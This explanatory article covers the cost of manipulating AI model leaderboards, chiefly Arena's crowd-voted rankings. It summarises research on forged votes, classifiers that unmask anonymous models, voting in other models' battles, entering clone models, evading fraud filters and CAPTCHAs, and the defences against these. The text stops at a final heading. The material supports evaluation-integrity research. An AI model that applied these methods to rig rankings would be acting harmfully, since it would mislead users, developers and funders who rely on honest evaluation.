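# What It Costs to Shift an AI Leaderboard: Manipulation Cost as a Measure of Robustness

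## What is the cost to shift a leaderboard?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by some measure of quality. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) points out that a high rank brings a developer users, publicity and funding. Developers may therefore have reason to seek a high rank without building a better model. The cost to shift a leaderboard is the least an attacker must spend, in a stated unit, to change the ranking in a stated way. The unit may be votes, test questions, training datasets, unpublished versions of a model or dollars.

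Researchers study this quantity under several names, including cost of attack, instance-level robustness, corruption tolerance and minimum number of perturbations. "Cost to shift" is a convenient label for all of these, not an established metric.

### Three kinds of leaderboard

On a crowd-voted arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Each comparison, with its vote, is called a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) set out this method for what is now the largest such site. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the site as Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

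In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. The Text leaderboard, updated on 22 November, ranked 427 chat models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors may vote as often as they like, but a vote counts only if they cast it before the models' names appear. Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies, including the developers it ranks.

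The operator of a benchmark suite runs every model on a fixed set of test datasets instead of relying on a crowd, then combines the results into one ranking with an aggregation rule such as the mean. A prominent suite in late 2026 is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, grouped into four categories worth 25% each (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

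Those nine evaluations differ in size. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and the hard subset of CritPt has 40, but each makes up 10% of the index. On a 100-point scale, answering one more question correctly in every run adds 0.01 points if it comes from HLE-Diamond and 0.25 points if it comes from CritPt. The set of evaluations also changes between versions of the index. Raschka (2026), who tracks the index for a gallery of model architectures, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the suite as well as changes in the models. The cost to shift the index therefore applies only to the version for which it was calculated.

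In a judge-model ranking, a language model replaces the human voter. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has models complete 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and a panel of judges compares their output in blind pairs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page describes an older example, in which GPT-4 grades 72 models on 500 items against one fixed baseline model. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) has 66 models judge one another and reaches a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements.

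These kinds of leaderboard overlap. Judge models grade several of the evaluations in the Intelligence Index, and their pairwise verdicts help determine the score on AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the total. Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, uses signals from users' sessions, and a judge model now decides whether an agent's command failed, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A developer who learned how to sway judge models could therefore gain on all three kinds of leaderboard.

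### From battles to scores

Arena turns its battles into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The formula uses only the difference between strengths, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) therefore sets one model's strength to zero as a reference point. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With two models, a − b equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins. With 427 models, each strength depends on all the battles, including those between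 other models.

An Arena score is a Bradley-Terry strength rescaled to the range of chess Elo ratings. As in chess, a 400-point gap gives the higher-rated model ten-to-one odds of winning, so a gap of d points gives it a winning probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The table shows this probability for several gaps, ignoring ties.

| Gap in Arena score | Chance that the higher model wins a battle | Expected lead in 10,000 battles |
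| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.1% | 29 votes |
| 7 | 51.0% | 201 votes |
| 10 | 51.4% | 288 votes |
| 34 | 54.9% | 975 votes |
| 100 | 64.0% | 2,801 votes |

A 10-point gap means that the higher model wins about 514 battles in every 1,000. The gaps at the top of the Text leaderboard are about this size. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place and 34 more than the model in fifteenth. In the software and IT services category, Arena showed a one-point lead after 3,086,586 votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between top models is shrinking. The closer two scores are, the smaller the share of votes an attacker must supply to reverse their order.

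People often call Arena scores Elo scores, but Fleisig and colleagues point out that true Elo ratings give recent games more weight, while Arena's method treats models as unchanging and gives a battle the same weight whenever it took place. A forged vote, one that an attacker adds and normal use would not have produced, therefore keeps the same weight in the ranking until someone removes it.

### Four choices behind every figure

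A figure for the cost to shift has a meaning only once four things are settled:

- The target model. A newcomer with few battles is usually easier to move than a veteran, because each forged vote makes up a larger share of its record.
- The goal, which might be one place up, first place, or a rival pushed down. On the November leaderboard, places seven to ten lay within two points of each other, so a climb of one place there would take far less than the 34 points between fifteenth place and first.
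- What the attacker can do: add votes, alter records, choose which versions of a model to submit, or train a model on the test questions.
- The unit of cost.

Attackers differ most in what they can do. Any visitor to an arena can add votes, but altering recorded votes requires access to the site's data. Among attackers who add votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues model a weak one who picks which two models meet but not which wins, and a strong one who picks both. Real visitors to Arena fit neither description. They decide the vote, but the site draws the pair and hides the names, so an attacker must recognise the models and may sit through many battles that are of little use. Converting a number of votes into a cost in money requires pricing the accounts, the labour and those extra battles.

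On a benchmark suite, the attacker is more likely to be the model's developer, who can manipulate the score through training. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can raise a score without a matching gain in ability. Its cost depends on whether the developer can obtain the items. For example, Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench on 657 private tasks, which a developer cannot simply download and train on.

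The definition refers to the least cost, which is hard to establish. A successful simulated attack on past data shows that the cost is no higher than what that attack spent, but a less costly attack may exist. A documented case also gives only an upper bound, though it does show that somebody was willing to bear that cost. Only a theorem can establish a lower bound. One such bound is corruption tolerance, the number of forged or altered records that a published ranking claim provably withstands.

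### A worked example

Suppose models A and B have met in 10,000 battles, and A leads by 400 votes, with 5,200 wins to B's 4,800. The fitted difference in strength is ln(5,200/4,800), or about 0.080, which is 14 points in Arena score. An attacker wants B to tie with A.

If the attacker can only add votes, each forged vote for B shortens A's lead by one. After 400 forged votes the count is tied at 5,200, and one more puts B ahead. If the attacker can instead reverse real votes in the record, each flip takes a win from A and gives it to B, which shortens the lead by two. After 200 flips the count is tied at 5,000, and the next flip puts B ahead. The cost of erasing the same lead is therefore 4% of the original battles for the first attacker and 2% for the second.

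Oyarhoseini and colleagues also treat a flip as deleting a vote and adding its opposite. In their simulated attacks on past data, changing the top model took 92 deletions or 46 flips, exactly two to one, on a set of 3,355 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions. On 10,501 battles from WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, it took 179 deletions or only 12 flips. The exact factor of two applies to the head-to-head count. When many models compete, each vote shifts the fitted strengths by a different amount, depending on which models met and how surprising the result was, so an attacker's best flips may be worth far more than two deletions.

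### Why a confidence interval measures something else

Arena already publishes a 95% confidence interval beside each score. Since November 2025 it has also published a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the models' intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The company, then called LMArena, released the code that computes the scores and intervals, so anyone can rerun the calculation on the battles it makes public.

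Both measures concern sampling error, or how much the scores might have differed if the site had collected another batch of votes from the same public. Both assume that every vote is genuine.

In the worked example, A won 52% of the battles, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 53%. This puts A's lead between roughly 7 and 21 Arena points. Two equally good models would produce a lead this large by chance about once in 16,000 such contests. A is ahead by any ordinary statistical standard, yet flipping 201 votes would reverse the order. The attack would not show up in the interval, which forged votes make slightly narrower because the formula counts them as extra data.

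Collecting more votes reduces sampling error much more reliably than it protects against manipulation. If A and B met a million times and A again won 52%, the interval would be a tenth as wide. The attacker would need 40,000 forged votes instead of 400, which is a real obstacle, but still only 4% of the battles. Larger samples also let a leaderboard separate models that are closer together. Between two nearly equal models, a lead passes the usual 95% test once it exceeds about 1.96 times the square root of the number of battles, which is 196 votes in 10,000 battles (2%) and 1,960 votes in a million (0.2%).

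In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. It expected the added votes to tighten confidence intervals and stabilise ranks faster. That is a fair expectation about sampling error, but the narrow leads that the tighter intervals confirm may still be cheap to forge.

An attacker may want more than a swap in rank, since careful readers discount a lead within the margin of error. In the example, the attacker needs about 600 forged votes or 300 flips for B to lead A by more than sampling error would explain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated a stricter goal, in which the lower-ranked model's whole interval must end up above the interval of the model it overtakes. This took on average 13 times as many changes as a swap in the scores alone, though in several of their datasets the changes needed were still fewer than 5% of the battles.

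## How many votes, and how much money, move a model on a crowd-voted arena?

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gave the first estimate of what such an attack would cost. In its simulation, an attacker needed 696 forged votes to lift the second-placed model on Arena to first place. The paper estimates that these votes would cost about $440 on a site with no defences, and that the same votes would cost about $99,000 under one of the stricter defences it discusses. The cost differs because the two sites let visitors do different things.

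The researchers told Arena's developers about the weakness in August 2024. Several of the developers then worked on the study, and Arena supplied the platform for simulating its leaderboard. The team cast its forged votes only in that simulation, so the vote counts are for an attack on past data, not the live site.

### Recognising an unnamed model

The attacker first works out whether one of the two anonymous answers comes from the target model, then votes for that model to promote it, or against it if it is a rival. Voting is easy, so the attack depends on being able to recognize the target model's answers.

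Asking the models who they are is of little use for rigging votes, because Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. Huang and colleagues tried five such questions on 22 models, with uneven results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified itself at least 98% of the time on every question, while Gemini 1.5 Flash never did. Many models gave only a family name such as "Llama", which does not distinguish one version from another.

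The method does work for identifying models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used it on the live site to identify 64 unreleased models from 10 providers, but failed to identify another 14. They were glad to have the votes discarded because they did not want to disturb the ranking they were studying.

An attacker can identify a model that does not name itself by collecting many models' answers to a prompt in advance and training a classifier to tell the target's answers from the rest. Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers per model for each prompt and used logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on how often each word appeared in an answer. For the seven models they report in detail, it was right on 92% to 96% of answers to ordinary English prompts. Accuracy was often higher for prompts about maths or code, and for prompts in some other languages.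 With well-chosen prompts, it passed 95% for most models. Using only the number of words in an answer gave 67% to 78% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

Attacking is easier for a developer promoting its own model, because it can keep records of what the model writes or make the output easier to recognise. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) assumed such an attacker, who can compute how likely the target model is to produce each word of an answer. For three small open models, they recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of answers from other models.

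Image models are even easier to tell apart. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) generated more than 150,000 images with 19 models, using 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis' image arena. For each prompt, they made several reference images with every model. They then attributed an unnamed image to the model whose reference images it most resembled on average, as measured by an existing image-recognition model. This was right about 87% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was 57% with one reference image per model and levelled off after 10 to 15. It rose to about 99% when the attacker could choose the most revealing prompts, or only had to decide whether an image came from one particular model.

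The 87% is probably the more important figure, because the attacker had no control over the prompts in that case. An image arena would therefore gain very little protection by supplying its own prompts. Recognition still costs money, since the attacker needs 10 to 15 reference images from each of 19 models, or 190 to 285 images for every new prompt. Naseh and colleagues did not estimate this cost or simulate how recognition would affect a ranking.

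### Why 696 votes take 45,000 interactions

Huang and colleagues ran their simulation on 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 users. They count each prompt sent to the arena as an interaction, whether or not a vote follows. Their simulated attacker recognises the target model with 95% accuracy and votes only when it detects the target. They recomputed the ranking after every 1,000 interactions until the target reached the desired place.

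| Goal | Real votes on the model | Forged votes needed | Interactions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the leader down to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| Raise 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Raise 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Raise 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Raise 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| Raise 129th to 79th | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

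The 696 votes are 0.04% of the votes in the data and 3.5% of the target model's own. The authors' rule of thumb is that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That holds for most of the moves they tested among the top five, but raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125.

The number of places a model moves is also a poor measure for comparing attacks, because lifting the lowest model by fifty places took fewer votes than lifting the third-placed model by two. Huang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of low-ranked models to their shorter voting records. A second possible reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a new vote changes the fitted scores in proportion to how far the result departs from the expected one. A model 400 Arena points above its opponent should win ten battles in eleven.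 One more win departs from that expectation by 1/11, while a loss departs from it by 10/11 and so has ten times the effect. Forged wins therefore add little to the score of a top model, which is already expected to beat most randomly drawn opponents, but they add more to the score of the weakest model, which is expected to lose almost every battle. The same asymmetry may help explain why demoting the leader took only 557 votes, though the leader also had the shortest record of the top five.

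An attacker needs far more interactions than votes because the site chooses which two models appear in each battle. If n models are equally likely to appear, a given model takes part in a fraction 2/n of battles. With 129 models that is 1.55%, or about one battle in 65, which matches the ratio of 45,000 interactions to 696 votes. The fraction shrinks as an arena adds models. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) put it at about 1% for an arena of more than 190 models, and looked for ways to exploit the other 99% of battles.

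Recognizing the target with 95% accuracy still produces many wrong votes on the arena, because the target appears in few battles. In the recognition tests, half the answers came from the target. In 45,000 interactions on the arena, only about 700 battles include it. If 5% of the other 44,300 trigger a false alarm, the attacker casts about 2,200 votes for the wrong models, roughly three for every vote that helps the target. The reported 696 votes cannot include these, because the target appears in only about that many battles.

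The stray votes are spread over more than a hundred models, so they barely hinder the attacker. When Huang and colleagues lowered the recognition accuracy from 100% to 90%, the number of votes needed to climb fifty places from the bottom rose from 1,246 to 1,383, and the number of interactions rose from 80,000 to 100,000. On a real site, though, stray votes would count towards any vote limit and give a fraud filter more votes to examine.

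The arena does not always sample models uniformly, however. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to the live arena. Two models from the Yi-Lightning family, which launched two days later, each produced 10% of the answers. Because each battle shows two answers, each model appeared in about one battle in five. At that rate, collecting 696 useful votes would take about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000. The sample is small and comes from a single day, but it concerns new models, which are easier to move in any case.

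Arena's stated policy on this changed during 2026. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in the version dated 30 April 2026, gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of Arena's adjustments. The newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that example but still allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience.

### From votes to dollars

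Huang and colleagues add up the attacker's bill as follows:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions (interactions or votes), and m is the most actions the site allows per account. The brackets round up, so ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of accounts the attacker needs. c_account is the price of one account, c_action is the price of one action, and c_detector is the one-time cost of building the classifier that recognises the target.

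Without defences, a single account can carry out the whole attack, and each action costs almost nothing. The main expense is the classifier, which needs fifty answers from each model for every prompt. At up to 512 tokens per answer (tokens are word fragments, the unit in which developers charge for text), that is up to 25,600 tokens per model. At the highest prices the authors found, this costs $0.128 for a proprietary model and $0.046 for an open one. With 10 proprietary and 20 open models, the total is about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. The authors add that Arena has always had some defences, so the $440 figure has never applied to the real site.

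If the site refuses prompts that someone has used before, the attacker needs a new prompt and a new classifier for every interaction. The attacker then pays the $2.20 each time, when it would otherwise be a small part of a one-time cost. Going from second to first takes 45,000 interactions, which would cost about $99,000. Going from fifth to first would cost about $453,000, and climbing four places from the bottom would cost about $53,000.

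These figures depend heavily on how the site applies the rule. Huang and colleagues describe it as rejecting or down-weighting used prompts when the site updates its leaderboard. If only prompts that led to a vote counted as used, an attacker could enter the same prompt again until the target appeared. Moving a model from second to first would then cost closer to 696 × $2.20, or about $1,500. The cost reaches $99,000 only if the site retires every prompt anyone enters, including those that nobody votes on. It also depends on how often the target appears. For a new model that appears in one battle in five, 3,500 interactions would cost about $7,700 even if the site retired every prompt.

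The rule also does little against a developer promoting its own model. If the developer can recognise its model's output on any prompt, for example by a hidden statistical mark in the text, it needs no new classifier and avoids most of the $2.20 cost. The paper acknowledges this. The $99,000 figure is therefore best read as an upper-bound estimate for an outsider facing a strictly enforced rule, at the API prices of the time.

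### What each defence adds to the bill

Huang and colleagues consider requiring a login the most effective way to raise c_account. Most honest visitors already have an email address or phone number, so they pay nothing extra. But people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the ranking measures. A login also achieves little without a limit on what each account can do, because an attacker could still carry out the whole attack from one account.

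Rate limits force an attacker to use more accounts by lowering m, the number of interactions each account is allowed. If a site allows 50 per account, the climb from second to first needs 900 accounts, which would have to cost $110 each to match the cost of the strict prompt rule. If the limit resets every day, 30 accounts can do the same work in 30 days, so the limit mainly slows the attacker down. That delay could still protect a new model's launch ranking, or any other result with a deadline. Huang and colleagues suggest setting m from the behaviour of ordinary users, for instance at the median, but that would also restrict the more active half of honest visitors.

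A CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, raises c_action because commercial services charge a fee to solve each one. At an illustrative fee of one cent, 45,000 tests would add $450. Zhao and colleagues report that their automated queries got past both of the checks Arena used in October 2024, Cloudflare's bot protection and Google's reCAPTCHA. They sent only 100 queries, so it is unclear whether 45,000 would have gone through.

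A site can also look for odd voting patterns. If it can discard an account's votes after the first twenty or so, that works like a lower m. Huang and colleagues tested a filter that compares a user's choices with those expected from honest voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of honest voters would look so unusual. By design, it also flags about 1% of honest users, or some 4,800 people in a dataset the size of theirs. The filter caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who followed the public leaderboard in those battles, because their votes looked like everyone else's.

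One proposed defense against attackers who copy the public ranking is to add random noise to the published scores. An attacker who follows the noisy ranking makes choices that honest voters would not make, and a site that knows the true scores can detect the difference. In simulation, more noise improved detection but also moved models further from their proper ranks. This displacement would be large at the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together. Noise would also make it harder for outsiders to check the ranking with Arena's public code.

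### Telling forged votes from careless ones

Any filter for forged votes must also handle noise in honest votes. Zhao and colleagues studied this noise using 55,000 real votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena. To simulate careless users who click at random, they first replaced a share of the recorded votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of their three test models rose five places, another fell five, and the third kept its rank.

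In the next experiment, a hostile developer controlled 10% of the battles and voted for its own model. Llama-2-7B rose from 21st to 17th place and Mistral-7B from 36th to 29th. When the developer controlled only 1% of the battles, the results were erratic, and Llama-2-7B fell two places even though the forged votes favoured it. The three test models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so each probably received very few forged votes in the 1% condition.

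Zhao and colleagues fixed the share of bad votes at 10% and measured how far models moved, while Huang and colleagues fixed the change in rank and measured how many votes it took. The 10% is therefore not the share of votes needed to shift a ranking. Ten per cent of the smaller dataset is 5,500 votes. Ten per cent of the larger one would be 167,000, over fifty times what the fifth-placed model needed to reach first.

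Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with unlimited time and separate criteria such as reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study is tiny, but if careful judges differ this much, a site that discards votes for disagreeing with the majority will discard many honest ones. A hostile voter can also avoid detection by voting on open-ended prompts, where any choice looks reasonable.

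Zhao and colleagues consider it more promising to judge users by their whole voting record, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. This works best for people who vote often, but the average user in Huang and colleagues' data had cast only 3.5 votes. An attacker who spreads votes thinly over many accounts would look much like other users, but would have to buy more accounts.

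No defence on this list stops an attacker who can hire many real people, as Huang and colleagues admit, so a site can only make the attack expensive.

### Which defences Arena uses in 2026

In January 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that Arena had Cloudflare bot protection, malicious-user detection and rate limits before their collaboration. Arena was then adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Zhao and colleagues also mention a filter for low-quality prompts and the removal of duplicates among the most common 0.1% of prompts. Removing duplicates loosely resembles the strict prompt rule but is much weaker, because an attacker can avoid popular prompts.

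Arena has since changed which votes it counts. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters, including the one for models that reveal their identity, more consistently across all votes, and began removing duplicate votes in its text-to-image and video arenas. It reported that the rankings changed very little. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on a video. Previously, other members of Arena's Discord community could vote too.

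Limits on use are harder to determine. A help page from Arena (2026), last updated in March, describes limits per model and on chats overall, partly to prevent automated use, but gives no numbers. In June, according to another page from Arena (2026), the company introduced a daily usage limit for everyone. Two months later, Arena (2026) described an experimental version of the system in which battles in the Text and Code arenas do not use up a visitor's daily credits. At least in that experiment, the daily limit does not restrict the battles that produce votes for the main leaderboard, so it does not cap m in the cost formula. A tight cap would also fit poorly with the unlimited voting that Arena promises in its FAQ, though the other rate limits may still slow down a heavy user.

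It is unclear whether a visitor must log in to vote. Arena's home page offers free sign-up to "unlock more" but doesn't list what an anonymous visitor can do. Arena's current evaluation policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed but describes no measures against manipulation.

An outsider therefore cannot fill in the formula for the current site. Arena does not give m in any of these documents, c_account depends on whether the site requires a login, which is unclear, and there is no sign of a rule that would raise c_action to $2.20 for text. Arena has a good reason to keep some of this private, since knowing the thresholds would help an attacker. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a 2026 article by a company that sells bot detection, similarly concludes that the published simulations do not show what it would cost to manipulate Arena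 today.

### Has anyone manipulated the votes?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of forged votes changing a ranking on Arena. Arena said in January 2025, in a note in the paper by Huang and colleagues, that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. It also reported no vote fraud in its changelog between August 2025 and October 2026.

Arena's September 2025 filter shows that Arena had seen voting patterns it did not trust. Arena said the filter was meant to remove arbitrary votes that do not reflect the quality of the answers. That description fits visitors clicking at random at least as well as it fits an attack.

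An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged Arena votes with a script and made money betting on the ranking. Arena replied that its defences would have filtered out such votes. Without the voting records, nobody outside the company can tell who was right.

In the best-documented intrusion, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit votes to the live site in October 2024, choosing "tie" every time to avoid distorting the data. The test showed that the site could accept automated votes, but not whether those votes would have survived later filtering or whether anyone could have cast enough of them to move a model on the leaderboard.

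Developers are not the only people with a motive to forge votes. Castle describes a bet on Polymarket, a site where people wager on future events, that pays out according to which company tops Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Anyone holding the right bet would profit from forged votes, which would only have to remain counted until noon. In a small informal test, Castle also found that answers from Google's and Anthropic's models to similar prompts differed visibly in structure. Castle has a commercial interest in the threat, but anyone can look up the terms of the bet.

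The lack of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried. In the simulation, 696 votes among 1.67 million changed the leader. Outsiders would struggle to notice an attacker who spread those votes over many accounts, particularly because Arena releases only part of its data. The company is in a far better position to look, but when it announced its filter for anomalous voters, it did not say how many votes it had removed or which models those votes had favoured.

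## Can a model rise through comparisons between other models?

A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the battles at once, so a vote between two other models can change which models rank above the target. Huang and colleagues' simulated attacker voted only in the one battle in 65 that included the target. An attacker who also votes in the other 64 can raise the target further in the same number of battles. A developer's model can also gain places when someone adds or withdraws another developer's model.

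### Why third models count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each model by the average probability that voters prefer it to each of the other models. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that every pair of models is compared equally often.

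The fitted strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal to its recorded number. If every pair of models meets equally often, all models have faced the same opposition, so the model with more total wins gets the higher strength, regardless of which opponents it beat.

Suppose three models meet in 1,000 battles per pair:

| Pair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A against B | B wins 520 to 480 |
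| A against C | A wins 720 to 280 |
| B against C | B wins 700 to 300 |

Suppose model B ranks first with 1,220 wins, ahead of A with 1,200 and C with 580. If an attacker working for A flips 21 of the votes that B won against C, B falls to 1,199 wins and A takes first place, although none of those votes involved A. The attacker would need to flip only 11 of the votes that B won against A, because each of those flips also adds a win to A and so closes the gap by two wins instead of one.

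A can also take first place without any forged votes. Suppose someone enters two copies of C, and each copy gets the same results as C in 1,000 battles against each other model. A gains 1,440 wins and B gains 1,400, so A leads by 2,640 total wins to 2,620, even though voters still prefer B to A by 520 to 480.

The property that fails here is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which in voting theory means that the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) discusses a weaker condition, which lets A's and B's results against C count but not a result between two other candidates, C and D. The Borda count meets this condition, since a flipped vote between C and D changes only their own totals. A real arena violates it because some pairs of models meet more often than others. If A has mostly faced C and B has mostly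 faced D, a vote for C over D makes A's past opponents look stronger and can lift A above B.

Forged votes work no matter how well the Bradley-Terry model fits the recorded results, but adding copies of C helps A in the example only because A does better than B against C and still loses to B. Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce that pattern because it gives each model a single strength. If the recorded results matched Bradley-Terry exactly, adding a copy of C would leave every strength unchanged.

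Real votes depart moderately from the rating model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 untied battles, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Correcting for such family effects improved the predicted odds but barely changed the leaderboard's order.

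Disagreement among voters can also cause a misfit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) has an example with three groups of voters, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Together, they prefer a to b 64% of the time, b to c 64% of the time and c to a 55% of the time. The Borda count, which ranks by average win rate, puts a first with 54% against 50% for b. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead, by 55% to 51%.

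### Forging votes in every battle

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues simulated an attacker who uses every battle. They used 90% of about 1.7 million past Arena votes on 129 models as the existing record and the other 10% to simulate other users' new votes. The attacker identifies both models in each battle, then chooses the option (a vote for either model, a tie or no vote) that most improves the target's score relative to the model ranked one place above it.

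The table gives the average gain for six target models, which started in 92nd place on average. It assumes that the attacker always identifies the models correctly and that nobody else votes in the meantime.

| Battles used | Places gained by voting only on the target | Places gained by voting in any battle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 14 |
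| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Over 20,000 battles, using every battle gains the target about twice as many places as waiting for it to appear, but takes far more forged votes. The target appears in only about 310 of those battles, so an attacker who waits for it casts about 310 votes to gain five places. An attacker who uses every battle may cast close to 20,000 to gain ten. Which method works better depends on the site's defences. A limit on battles per account favours voting in all of them, while a filter that inspects votes favours waiting for the target.

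An attacker can raise a target model's rank by voting only in battles between other models. With 20,000 such battles, the target rose five or six places. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the target still rose four to six places. When honest users cast 100,000 votes at the same time, it rose about one place less.

The ten-place gain was largely due to the choice of targets, most of which were small open models well down the ranking. For 22 other models, including most of the leaders at the time, Min and colleagues found an average gain of about two places, compared with one when the attacker voted only on the target. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place whatever the attacker did, but an older preview of GPT-4 rose from 12th to 5th under one version of the attack.

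A more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes. This time the attacker relied on trained classifiers, which identified the right model about 80% of the time on new prompts. Four target models gained five places on average when the attacker had the full voting record, and three when it had only the public scores. They gained about two when the attacker recognised the target perfectly but ignored battles between other models.

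One defence they tested discards any vote that contradicts a confident prediction from past scores. With the threshold at 70%, the gain from 20,000 battles fell from ten places to six or seven. But the filter also discards many honest votes. If a model should win 75% of its battles against some opponent, the filter discards the votes from the 25% it honestly loses, and the model starts to look unbeatable.

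Oyarhoseini and colleagues later compared their own method of choosing votes with a version of this attack. To move a model into or out of the top places, their method needed about 74 changes on average across seven datasets, while the older one needed about 92.

### A cheap rule of thumb

To choose the best vote, an attacker has to recalculate the scores for every battle. Fleisig and colleagues compared this "greedy" method with a much simpler rule in a simulation on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. Under the simple rule, the attacker votes for the target when it appears and for the worse model in every other battle. The attacker doesn't need to calculate anything or recognise any model except the target, but must be able to tell which of two other answers is worse.

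Both attackers could add up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the dataset. The greedy method lifted models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose more than ten. The simple rule lifted them by up to 15 places, and 21 rose more than ten. The simple rule did better near the top, where it could bring 15 different models into the top five, compared with eight for the greedy method. A greedy attacker takes the best immediate step each time, which may not produce the best sequence of votes.

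A smaller climb takes far fewer votes. Many of the models could gain two or three places with under 2% of the votes, or fewer than 2,000. As in the other simulations, the main results assume that the attacker can identify the relevant models. In a separate test, simple identification methods were right more than 80% of the time for most open models, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for three proprietary ones, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

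### Entering copies of another model

In the same simulation, Fleisig and colleagues tested adding copies of another model, as in the three-model example. Voting theorists call this strategic nomination. For each target, they searched for the model whose copies would help it most and added ten copies of that model. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74. Combining the copies with prompts chosen to suit the target raised one model by 45 places.

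The site would also have to collect votes on the ten entries. An average model in this dataset took part in about 3,600 battles, so ten copies with equally long records would add about 36,000, more than a third of the original dataset. Honest visitors would cast those votes at no expense to the attacker, but the attacker would have to get ten near-identical models accepted and then wait. A site could prevent this by refusing to list many similar models at once.

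The 15-place jump is probably too high an estimate for a real attack. The simulation gave each copy the same battle results as the original. With 55 models there are 1,485 possible pairs, so an average pair met only about 67 times, and chance alone can easily shift a win rate by six percentage points over so few battles. If the target had been lucky against the chosen model, the simulation copied that luck ten times. Real copies would collect fresh votes, and much of the luck would average out. Searching 54 candidates for the most helpful one makes the problem worse, because the search tends to pick models against which the target was lucky. (A developer can also exploit luck by entering clones of its own model, which is a different strategy.)

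### The models that move most easily

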